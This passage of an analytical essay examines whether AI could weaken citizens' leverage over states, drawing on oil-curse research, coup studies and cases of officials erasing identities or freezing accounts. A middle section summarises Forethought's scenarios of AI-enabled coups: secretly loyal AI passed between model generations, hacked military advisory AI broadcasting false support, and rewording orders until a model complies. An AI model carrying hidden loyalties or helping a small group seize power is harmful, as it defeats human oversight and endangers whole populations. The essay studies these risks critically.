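Longer histories also have a drawback, because they span a change in the oil business. Foreign companies kept much of the profit in many producing countries until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross, in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after that change. If they are right, oil does little harm unless the ruler gets the money. The effect of AI on a state would similarly depend on how much of the income from AI the state collected, a point on which Drago and Laine disagree with Carvalho.

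The studies give reasonable support to the idea that a government with its own source of income can more easily avoid becoming democratic, but much less to the idea that a windfall will destroy an established democracy. Ross found that the effect of oil shrinks as countries get richer. In his model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy index score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if income per person is $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no visible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

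### Why Norway is different

When Norway found oil, it already had institutions that could control the money. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption, a working legal system and a press that watched the government. The state put much of the oil income into a fund that is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

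Norway shows that citizens can control a windfall while the state also depends on their work. About 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs its teachers, nurses and engineers. Its example is encouraging for rich democracies facing a windfall from AI, but no country has yet shown what happens when the state stops depending on its citizens' work.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army, and it has to plan for when the oil runs out or loses its value. AI would not run out, and with robots it could take over much of the remaining work. So even if Haber and Menaldo are right about oil, an intelligence curse would still be possible, though it would lose its best historical evidence.

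### Could votes replace the leverage of work?

An unemployed person's vote counts the same as an engineer's. Retired people are the best current example of political power without paid work. Governments in rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, and politicians who try to cut them often lose support. If AI put most people out of work, they would be a much larger group of voters than pensioners are now, with a strong common interest in receiving part of the income from AI.

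Pensioners do have allies with jobs, since workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. A more serious difficulty is that votes only matter if the loser leaves office and the winner can carry out what people voted for. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while a state that needed its people less found it easier to ignore them. Carvalho adds that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and industrial production. Soldiers and officials who refuse to help a leader ignore an election have leverage because their work is still needed.

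But voters who already have rights are in a better position than Europeans who had to win them. They can use their votes to pass laws while employers and the state still need their work. For this reason, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* calls on states to pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It is less certain that the tax would survive, because a parliament can repeal a tax as easily as pass one, and AI companies that pay most of the state's revenue would be well placed to ask for the repeal.

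### Could people live from ownership instead of work?

Various proposals would spread ownership of AI companies so that people have an income without working. How well this would protect people depends on the form of ownership. A government can stop paying dividends from a national fund. People who hold shares in their own names are more independent because they can sell them or move the money elsewhere, though a small shareholder has almost no say in what the company does. All owners also rely on courts that will defend their property against more powerful people.

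Drago and Laine suggest that competition between states would make redistribution difficult, because a state that taxed AI to fund a basic income could fall behind one that did not. This is less convincing if AI makes the economy grow as much as they expect. If an economy became ten times as large, the state could use a tenth of it to pay its people an income equal to the whole of the old economy. Rivals might still gain something by spending that tenth on data centres, but voters in a country at peace could reasonably accept that disadvantage. Paying for redistribution may be easier than securing it politically, because the people who receive the money would have less leverage if the payments stopped.

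### Would people still pay for human work?

Some customers may want a person to do the job even when a machine could, as many parents would with teachers. Drago and Laine agree about the parents, but answer that a state that no longer benefits from educated workers has no incentive to fund schools, and that parents without an income can't pay for them. This reply works only if the earlier safeguards have already failed, because parents could otherwise use their votes to make the state fund schools or their shares to hire teachers themselves. Demand for human work could help people keep an income, but only if customers have money to spend on it.

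People may also lose valuable skills before AI has replaced them. Carvalho describes a school student who reads that an AI system now beats 85% of human competitors in coding contests and decides not to learn to code. If many students do the same, fewer people in the next generation can outperform the system, even if it doesn't improve, and firms have more reason to use AI. Students could learn something else instead, as they have done before, but Carvalho doubts that there will be many new skills that people can learn and AI cannot.

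### What labour's share of income shows so far

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, should fall if the argument is right. Kulveit and colleagues, using figures from before 2025, put it at around 60% of the US economy and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. Carvalho writes that it fell dramatically as companies moved manufacturing abroad and unions lost power. They disagree partly because the measure and period chosen affect the result. An official US series for non-farm businesses has drifted down since about 2000. That fall began long before companies used language models, so AI cannot have started it.

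There is some evidence of change in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks. In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records to find a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI since companies had widely adopted generative AI. More experienced workers in the same occupations had not suffered a similar decline. This suggests that AI was affecting who got hired at the start of a career, but it provides little evidence about whether workers as a whole were losing influence over employers, let alone over governments.

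The labour share can also mislead in both directions. If an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while total wages grow from 60 to 120, the labour share falls from 60% to 12%, even though workers earn twice as much as before. The share could also stay high while most people become easy to replace, if a few AI researchers earn enormous salaries, which count as labour income just as a cleaner's wages do.

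Strike records would be more informative. If employers can already replace workers with AI, workers in exposed occupations should be winning fewer strikes and getting worse settlements than workers in similar jobs that AI cannot do, even where employment has hardly changed. Similar evidence for governments would be that those getting more of their revenue from AI companies start to spend less on schools and give way to protesters less often. Revenue figures alone would not be enough, as Norway shows.

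## Can a small group hold power once machines do the work of soldiers and officials?

A strike can cost a ruler money, and he can also lose office if the soldiers he sends to break it refuse to act. Every ruler needs people to use force, collect taxes, keep records and pass on orders. In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies civil resistance, traced the idea that rulers depend on people in these "pillars of support" to the theorist Gene Sharp.

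Machines that could do the work of soldiers and officials might let a ruler hold power with help from very few people. How much everyone else would lose depends on how well human soldiers and officials protect them now.

### Whose support does a ruler need?

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) calls the people whose support keeps a ruler in office the winning coalition. They come from a larger group, the selectorate, made up of everyone with some chance of joining the coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is all the voters, and the winning coalition is those a leader needs to win. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but he stayed in power with the support of the Republican Guard and his own clan.

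The number of supporters a ruler needs affects how he spends money. Suppose he has £1 billion. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give them £1 million each, which should keep them happy. If he needs 10 million, he can give them only £100 each, and he will probably please them more by spending the money on hospitals and courts, which also help everyone else.

Small coalitions also tend to be more loyal. If a new ruler picked 1,000 supporters at random from a selectorate of 10 million, someone who had helped him to power would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among them. Most coalition members are therefore better off staying with their current ruler, even a bad one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe that leaders who produce poverty and misery stay in office much longer than leaders who make their countries richer.

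*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful these concepts are for autocracies, which may have no working rules about who chooses the next ruler. The sizes of the two groups are also hard to measure. But the theory explains why it matters whether a ruler can replace his supporters. Soviet leaders could easily replace a disloyal official because they could promote almost any citizen. AI that could do a general's or a minister's job would make every supporter replaceable, except perhaps the people who control the AI.

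### Why do soldiers wait to see what others do?

In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argued that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by choosing the side that most others choose. An officer may go to prison for joining a coup that fails or resisting one that succeeds, so he has to guess what his colleagues will do while they are guessing what he will do.

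In the review *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. The Soviet coup of 1991 shows how much expectations matter. The plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters were almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled an attack on parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

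Orbach thinks Singh underrates belief. In February 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and nobody important could support it after that. Orbach also notes that seven of Singh's eight case studies are from Ghana. According to a review in Australian Outlook, senior officers may succeed more often because they command more troops rather than because others expect them to win.

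A soldier who thinks a coup is wrong may still join it if he expects the other soldiers to, but he is less likely to expect that if he knows they also think it is wrong.

### How often does refusal bring a ruler down?

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, examined 40 cases from 1946 to 2014 in which mostly peaceful protesters demanded that an autocrat go, the police could not contain them, and the ruler needed the army. Adding up the cases they list gives these totals:

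| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence against protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused, or sided with protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Took power itself | 6 | 6 | 1 (of 5 with data) |

Armies used violence in nearly half the cases, so people cannot count on soldiers to refuse. Rulers were more likely to fall when the army refused, but most fell even when it obeyed. Refusal made a much larger difference to whether the country was a democracy five years later. Most countries where the army refused were democracies by then, while most of those where it used violence were not.

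Rulers who fell despite repression most often lost support within their own regimes. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, but Władysław Gomułka's colleagues in the Politburo soon removed him from power. Robot soldiers would not have kept him in power unless he could also have ruled without the Politburo.

The totals don't prove that refusal caused the falls. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Christoph Dworschak, who argues that security forces join the side they expect to win. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) likewise proposes that whether soldiers see the regime as fragile influences them, as well as what it pays them. Some armies may therefore have refused because the ruler was already falling. Their refusal could still have hastened his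 fall by convincing others that he would lose power.

A refusal does not always put ordinary people in charge either. Sudan's army turned against President Omar al-Bashir in 2019 after months of protest, but it seized power itself. Further protests forced the generals to share power with civilians until another coup ended the arrangement (Neu, 2021).

Rulers already try to make soldiers less likely to refuse orders. Tófalvi (2013), in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, hypothesises that autocrats buy soldiers' loyalty with money and privileges, and recruit them in ways that keep them distant from the rest of society. Rulers also commonly divide the forces so that no general can easily organise a coup. But Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that forces were more likely to defect during an uprising if the ruler had used a broad set of such precautions. Dworschak found that the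 effect of dividing the forces depends on the ruler's reason for doing it, and that dividing them so that units can specialise makes defection less likely.

A ruler may therefore have to choose between protection from his generals and protection from protesters. Obedient machines could protect him from both. Protection from generals might matter more, since Croissant and colleagues report that coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, while nonviolent mass protests removed only 7%.

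Protesters facing machines would also lose the chance to win over the soldiers and officials sent against them. Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), found that major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. They argue that soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides when the people they face are unarmed. A drone might fire whether or not the crowd is armed. Peaceful protesters would still keep part of their advantage, because they would find it easier than violent ones to attract supporters at home and sympathy abroad.

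### Did mass armies help people win the vote?

If rulers have to share power with the people whose obedience they need, they should have shared more when they needed millions of soldiers. The sociologist Max Weber traced democratisation to the rise of disciplined infantry. After Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners for the vote demanded "one man, one gun, one vote", and most Swedish men gained the vote within a decade. In 1918, after the First World War had brought millions of men into the army, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30.

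But mass armies were neither necessary nor sufficient for equal voting rights. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had no mass army and no plans to conscript them. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1814, but its voting system still gave the rich far more weight until 1918. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. Military service may have strengthened people's claim to the vote without forcing those in power to accept it.

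The effect of mass armies is also hard to separate from other changes. Many countries built them in the same decades that they built factories and schools and workers formed unions, and any of these other changes could have given ordinary people more influence. Britain and the United States kept universal suffrage after they ended conscription, which is encouraging for people whose military service is no longer needed. But both countries still needed volunteers, who might refuse unlawful orders.

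### What changes when an order needs ten people instead of 500?

Suppose an order can succeed only if everyone involved obeys, and each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing. If the order needs 500 people, the chance that they all obey is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If a ruler replaces 490 of them with machines that always obey, the chance that the remaining ten all obey is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

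Real orders rarely need every person. If 450 of the 500 were enough, independent refusals would almost never stop the order, because on average only five people would refuse. A single refusal matters most when the person controls something nobody else can easily provide, such as a key or a password. Otherwise many people have to refuse together. For example, the American official who refused to mark living people as dead could prevent it only if nobody else would do it.

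Soldiers' refusals also depend on one another, because soldiers share commanders and news and watch what others do. If all 500 copied one person who had a 1% chance of refusing, the order would succeed 99% of the time, whether it needed 500 people or ten. But copying can also cause a mutiny if others follow a single soldier who refuses.

A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how replacing a single soldier with a machine could prevent a mutiny. Suppose the first of 100 soldiers refuses an order whatever the others do, the second refuses if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on. All 100 end up refusing. If a machine that always obeys replaces the first soldier, nobody refuses, although 99 of the 100 are still human. If the ruler instead replaced the 40 soldiers who would refuse last, the other 60 would still refuse.

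Real units are less orderly than this, and a ruler wouldn't know whom to replace, but the model helps explain why a regime that looks stable can collapse quickly. It also means that the share of an army that is automated is a poor measure of how much protection people have lost. A few machines could remove much of that protection if they replaced the soldiers whose refusal would have encouraged everyone else to refuse.

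### How could a leader use AI to seize power?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The argument is based on three risk factors: AI openly loyal to a leader, AI secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

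Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader instead of the law or an office. A head of state is well placed to demand it, because he is often the formal commander of the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival country. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, the robots obey it in some circumstances. A senior officer could do the same if enough of the robots took orders from him.

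A president could also replace civil servants with AI that follows his directives after only a minimal legal check. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, the president could watch far more people and enforce neglected laws against his opponents. He could also automate the bodies that are supposed to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. He would not need robot soldiers at first, though he would still need the army not to intervene.

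A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden allegiance to a person or group while it appears to serve someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the most likely source, though a government official, senior employee or foreign state could also be responsible. The company head might first replace human researchers with AI that openly obeys him. He could then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. Eventually an army might buy systems that would carry out a coup on his order. Such loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially for outsiders whose own AI is weaker than the developer's. Forethought says that in 2025 it would still have been very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing.

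Exclusive access means a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. This could be dangerous even if the army had no autonomous weapons yet. The head of a company with automated factories could design and build weapons before the government understood what was happening. If the army did have robots, a president or a group of officers with privileged access to AI for hacking might use it to disable some of the robots and take control of the rest. They could also use AI to win elections, find gaps in constitutional limits and choose the best moment to act.

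In another scenario, which fits Singh's theory closely, a few officers hack the AI that most of an army relies on for strategic advice. They use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Messages from an AI that every officer consulted and trusted might be much harder to contradict.

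### How do the three risks reinforce each other?

A company's leader could use AI that openly obeys him to build secret loyalties into other AI systems, with few human colleagues left to notice. Exclusive access to better AI would help him hide those loyalties from outside experts. The secretly loyal systems could then perform badly for everyone else, making his access to capable AI more exclusive. A head of state could similarly ask a powerful AI adviser how to get loyal systems into the army and whether they were loyal enough to support a coup.

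Forethought combines all three in an invented scenario set in 2030. The US government merges its most advanced AI work into one project. The project's director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it build secret loyalty to him into everything it designs. The armed forces adopt these systems. When the president moves towards a war, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

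Long stories like this one can sound more probable than they are. If a plot needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plot has only about a 3% chance. Here each step makes the next one easier, so the chance would be higher than this calculation suggests, and a coup could also happen in several other ways. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but does not estimate a probability. Its scenarios show how a coup could happen but don't establish that one is likely.

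History also gives reason to qualify Forethought's claim that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. Armies have often fired on unarmed crowds, and officers in coups have often joined the side they expected to win. Replacing soldiers and officials with machines would remove both the moral objections some of them have and a ruler's uncertainty about who will obey. That uncertainty can stop a coup even when few soldiers have moral objections, as it did in Moscow in 1991.

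### How much of this work have machines taken over?

In 2026, no large state's army can do without human soldiers. Russia and Ukraine have used drones on an enormous scale, but they have also mobilised hundreds of thousands of people to fight, repair equipment and move supplies. A drone operator can kill more people than a rifleman could, so a massacre may require fewer people, though the operators and the people who supply them can still refuse.

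A coup would not require a fully automated army. Forethought notes that plotters have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. Otherwise, a few hundred robots could seize a palace and still lose to the rest of the army. But the robots could make other forces less willing to resist. In an ordinary coup, an officer can't be sure that the plotters' own troops will stay loyal. If he knew that their robots could not change sides, he would have one more reason to expect the plotters to win.

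Civil services can remove officials from some decisions without advanced AI. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to claim money back from people on welfare. Staff did much less checking than before, and no official had to decide whether each demand was fair. The scheme produced unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of people. The government conceded a test case in 2019, so people could still get help from a court when no official had checked their case. Most states still need people for much of their other work, such as inspecting buildings, making arrests and running elections.

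### Would AI refuse an unlawful order?

AI companies train their public chatbots to refuse some harmful requests, but this gives little assurance about military AI, whose buyers may ask for more obedient systems. Forethought says that today's military systems only follow instructions, and that their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. It also notes that determined users can bypass the safeguards on existing models, and that employees of AI companies use versions with few safeguards.

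AI also changes the earlier calculation because 500 robots that run the same model don't make independent decisions, as 500 people might. If one copy obeys an order, the others probably will too. A leader could also test the order on a copy in private and keep rewording it, whereas he could not safely ask hundreds of colonels whether they would join a coup. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of working, he would have about a 95% chance of finding one that worked within 300 attempts.

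But the same uniformity could stop a coup. If the model reliably refused to take part, every machine would refuse at once, without waiting to see who was winning. The machines would have no careers to protect and no families for the plotters to threaten. Such an army might be safer than a human one, because it would obey neither a general trying to overthrow the government nor a president trying to cancel an election.

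A model that refuses unlawful orders would be hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may both claim to be acting lawfully, and the robots may not have enough information to determine who is right. Military leaders may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse their orders, especially in wartime. And whoever can retrain the model can remove the safeguard from every robot at once, which nobody can do with an army of people. The protection would then depend on how many people had to approve a change to the model.

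### Would rivals have AI that could stop them?

A small group would find it harder to seize power if parliament, the courts, the opposition and other companies had comparable AI. They could use it to look for weaknesses in military systems, spot suspicious purchases and expose false claims. Forethought expects this protection to weaken as training costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research, and if governments merge AI projects for security. In April 2025 it noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

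Several companies still compete to build the most capable models in 2026, so the single dominant project in Forethought's scenario does not exist. But a company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. A lead of a few months may matter little now, but it may matter a great deal if AI makes research much faster.

A leader's opponents could have comparable AI and still lack comparable force. A member of parliament with an excellent AI adviser could discover a plot and warn the public, but the adviser could not stop a robot sent to her door. Rival AI would therefore help most before a leader controlled an automated army. After that, his opponents would need machines of their own, or people who could switch his off.

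### Could a small group stay in power afterwards?

Seizing a capital is easier than running a country, because the new rulers would still depend on the people who supply their electricity, food, spare parts and chips. Forethought argues that AI could take over this work too, and that a ruler could eventually replace even the people who helped him take power.

The prospect of machines replacing people could also make a coup harder to start. Suppose ten people are planning one and each controls something essential. Nine of them know that once machines can do everything, the tenth may no longer need them. In an ordinary small coalition, the ruler has to keep rewarding his supporters because he depends on them. Here he could promise them wealth for life, but they would have no way to make him keep the promise after he had replaced them.

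The engineers and officers a leader needs might help him because they are afraid, do not see what is coming, or each expect to end up in control. He might also need them only for small tasks that look harmless, such as approving a contract or changing an access rule. Anyone who understood the whole plan would have good reason to refuse, but could do so only while the leader still needed them.

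## How can an institution erase a person's identity or cut off their money?

An official who changes one database entry can cause the person named in it to lose their job, bank account and pension, because employers, banks and welfare offices all check the same few records. The change can seem small and harmless to the official. Civil death is the loss of legal identity, and with it the ability to work, own property, bank, travel or sue.

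Suppose 100 organisations rely on one central register. An official who can edit the register can exclude someone from all 100 with a single change, such as recording her as dead. The organisations then carry out his decision without knowing that anyone has made one, since a bank clerk, for example, sees only that the customer is listed as dead. Without the register, he would have to persuade each organisation separately, and some would probably refuse.

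Reversing the change is harder. The person has to prove that the register is wrong, often with documents that the change has made invalid. Every organisation that copied the entry then has to correct its copy.

### Living people on the US death list

The US Social Security Administration keeps a record of everyone who has applied for a Social Security number. When staff enter a date of death, a computer copies the entry overnight to the Death Master File, a database that government agencies, banks and other businesses use.

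In April 2025 the Social Security Administration marked more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had asked it to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers. In CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants*, a White House spokeswoman said that removing the "monetary incentive" to stay would encourage people to leave. A month earlier, the agency had written that a mistaken death report stops a person's benefits and that fixing the mistake is "long and challenging".

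The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* reports that by 18 April, nearly three dozen people had gone to Social Security offices, proved they were alive and had their records restored. They were about half of one per cent of the roughly 6,300 people listed as dead. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the agency later confirmed that it had stopped listing the group as dead in early June. According to the New York Times, it instead listed them as "unverified" in a system that banks use to check Social Security numbers, which could still cause them trouble.

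Official documents, public statements and press reports support the account so far. Most of the detail about how it happened comes from Jeremiah Schofield, who worked at the agency for 25 years. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) published his sworn declaration in June 2026, along with a longer disclosure by his lawyers that also draws on anonymous staff.

Schofield says he refused to enter the deaths because nobody had shown him evidence that the people had died, and that the agency's lawyers agreed it would be illegal. His refusal did not stop the entries, because another office could edit the same records. Staff there made the entries while he and his colleagues looked for a lawful alternative. According to the disclosure, they had wanted several days to check the list, but the chief information officer told them that the White House was calling and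 the work had to be done that day. They finished by the next morning. Schofield found out when local offices began asking what to do about living people whose records listed them as dead.

He also alleges that the Department of Homeland Security sent a second list, with 2.7 million names, in late April. A colleague checked a random sample of 25 and found that nearly all were citizens or lawful residents, and only two needed further investigation. The sample is small, but if it was random, probably no more than about 26% of the whole list needed investigation, which would leave some two million people with no sign that they were in the country unlawfully.

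Schofield says he later listened on speakerphone as Jon Koval explained the purpose of the second list. Koval had come to the agency with the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, and had since moved to Homeland Security. According to Schofield, Koval expected that people on the list would either have their lives ruined and leave the country, or go to a government office to correct the record, where immigration officers would detain them.

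As far as Schofield knew when he left in October 2025, nobody had marked the 2.7 million people as dead. His account of the second list is sworn testimony, but it is still an allegation. White House officials had defended the first list by saying the people on it had criminal records or were on a terrorism watchlist. The disclosure cites a Washington Post report that this list included a 13-year-old, and that staff who checked some of the youngest people on it found no evidence of crimes.

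### Nicaragua's erased citizens

Nicaragua has gone much further against a smaller number of people. The UN Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua (2025) counted 452 people who lost their nationality by court order between February 2023 and September 2024. Only one of them still lives in the country. Others lost their nationality without any legal process.

*Report of the Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua* (2025) describes how Nicaragua began taking away people's nationality. On 9 February 2023 the government expelled 222 political prisoners to the United States, and a court declared them traitors. The constitution did not allow the state to take away their nationality, so the National Assembly voted that day to amend it, and passed a law applying the amendment before it had come into force. Six days later a court removed the nationality of 94 more people, most of them already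 abroad. The experts found no evidence of criminal proceedings. In 2024 another court order took the nationality, civil rights and assets of 135 people whom the government had expelled to Guatemala.

Some Nicaraguan exiles discovered what had happened only when they asked for a civil record and officials told them they did not exist. *Exile and civil death* (2023), by FIDH, an international federation of human-rights groups, reports that at least 43 of the first 317 people to lose their nationality could not get copies of their records. The state also erased the birth entries of some of their children. Vilma Núñez, a human-rights defender and senior FIDH officer who stayed in Nicaragua, went to collect the pension she had received for 22 years and learned that she was no longer in the system. Later she could not get her monthly medicine.

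Erasing a person's identity can also harm people outside the dispute. Ernesto Medina, a former university rector, had inherited a house with his eleven siblings, and they sold it in 2022. After he lost his nationality in 2023, the buyer could not register the house because Medina's name was on the deed. Police occupied the house and the state confiscated it. By August 2023, the authorities had seized at least 78 homes and other properties.

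All this required many institutions to cooperate. The UN experts name ten, including the army, the courts, the municipalities and the electoral council. They say the ruling party places "political secretaries" inside public bodies to make sure staff follow its orders, so the number of officials involved gave the victims little protection. The government did not answer the experts' letters, and the experts' standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. But FIDH quotes the president of the National Assembly as confirming that the institutions had all worked under the same order.

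### Frozen accounts in Canada and sanctioned judges in The Hague

A government can also cut off someone's money without erasing their identity, by ordering banks to freeze their accounts. In February 2022 Canada's government declared an emergency over protests against Covid rules, in which lorry drivers had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. It told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved, without needing a court order, and protected the banks from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. Police gave the banks names, and the banks froze more than 200 accounts holding about C$8 million, including some joint accounts that protesters shared with their spouses.

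The government ended the emergency after nine days, and the banks unfroze the accounts. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable and that the financial measures had breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026. The protesters had a legal remedy that exiled Nicaraguans did not, but it came long after the freeze had achieved its purpose.

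A state can also cut off people who are not its citizens. During 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on eight judges of the International Criminal Court, partly over arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. One of them, Nicolas Guillou, a French judge working in The Hague, told Le Monde that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. Some banks outside the United States also refuse to serve people under US sanctions.

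A European bank might drop such a customer even if its own country's law doesn't require it. Suppose his account earns the bank €200 a year, and keeping it carries a one in 1,000 chance of a €10 million American fine. The expected fine is €10,000, fifty times what the account earns in a year. The US government therefore doesn't need to persuade the bank that the judge did anything wrong.

At the end of 2025 the sanctions on the judges were still in force. A federal judge in Maine had stopped the US government from penalising two American human-rights advocates for working with the court's prosecutor, but her ruling did not restore anyone's bank account. The European Union can legally forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions, but it had not done so for these sanctions.

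None of these four cases needed advanced AI. The people responsible used ordinary databases, court orders and lists of names, and relied on other organisations to act on them.

### What AI could change

AI could make it much cheaper to choose targets. As an invented example, suppose an official takes an hour to read someone's file and decide whether they oppose the government. Reading a million files would take a million hours, or about 550 years of full-time work. If AI could do the same work for five cents a file, the total would be $50,000. Nicaragua's ruling party has units in every neighbourhood that report on people. A government with capable AI could examine the records of people nobody had informed on.

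The same ability could protect people from mistakes. A competent AI system checking the list of 2.7 million would quickly have found the citizens on it, and an honest government would have removed them. But mistakes can also restrain a government. If it cuts off two million people by mistake, many of them will have lawyers, relatives and votes, whereas most other people may hardly notice if it accurately picks out 5,000 critics.

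AI would also make databases easier to join. Agencies spell names differently and keep old addresses, so combining their records takes work. In the first Social Security list, about 40 of roughly 6,000 records had a discrepancy, such as a name and birth date that did not match the number. At the same rate, a list of 2.7 million would have about 18,000 such records. AI could resolve many of these discrepancies and connect records that no one designed to work together, such as leases, pensions and company registers. A government that wanted to seize all of someone's property could then find every deed in her name.

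AI would speed up the checking of names more than the editing of a register. The Social Security Administration's computers could already process hundreds of thousands of records overnight, but checking the names was slow. If AI did the checking, a government could go from a list of names to a finished purge before anyone outside the government had heard of it. Courts would struggle to keep up. Canada's state of emergency lasted nine days, and the first court decision against it took almost two years.

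Fewer officials would also have to agree. If AI agents maintained the registers, one person with authority over the agents might be enough. This removes a check on rulers, as the previous section explained, and it could remove witnesses too. The public knows about the alleged second list because Schofield was in the room and was willing to testify. AI agents may log their actions in detail, but the person who gave the order might also control the logs.

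AI's effect on appeals is the hardest to predict. Someone the agency has wrongly marked as dead must currently visit an office, and may wait weeks for an appointment. AI could examine the evidence and restore her record in minutes, but an institution could also use it to reject appeals just as quickly. Even a fair AI reviewer would miss many mistakes if it relied on the same faulty records as the original decision. Some people might be unable to appeal at all because they would need a valid identity to log in.

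### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

An automated system can do great harm while officials and judges are still formally in charge. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. Claimants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. An official reviewed the highest-scoring claims without knowing why they had scored high. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their childcare costs, could have to repay a whole year's benefit, which for some was tens of thousands of euros.

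The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. Many cases began with fraud investigations into childcare agencies, and the ruinous repayments came from a strict reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court supported until 2019. Parents could appeal, but for years this helped them little because the judges read the law the same way the officials did. A more accurate model would have accused fewer innocent people, but a parent who made a minor error in her claim could still have faced ruinous repayments.

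Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, found a similar pattern in six other AI systems, from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Many of the features that help authoritarian practices were present in both democracies and autocracies, including joined databases, the use of administrative records for policing, and human review that is mainly a formality. The researchers had expected the features to differ between the two.

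Few of the systems' dangerous features depended on sophisticated AI. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, collect data with advanced computer vision, but reports indicate that simple rules determine whom they detain. Lavender, a system Israel's military used to suggest targets in Gaza, had an error rate of about 10%, and analysts reportedly spent just 20 seconds checking whether a target was male. Sania and colleagues conclude that the danger does not require highly capable models. Waiting for AGI before limiting such systems would therefore be a mistake.

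The study provides less evidence about how much democracy helps. Its six systems are not a representative sample, because each had to have enough public documentation in English, and the study looked for features that enable abuse before those that prevent it. But one of its cases suggests that political institutions still matter. Amsterdam developed SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, then scrapped it after tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch. It is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled.

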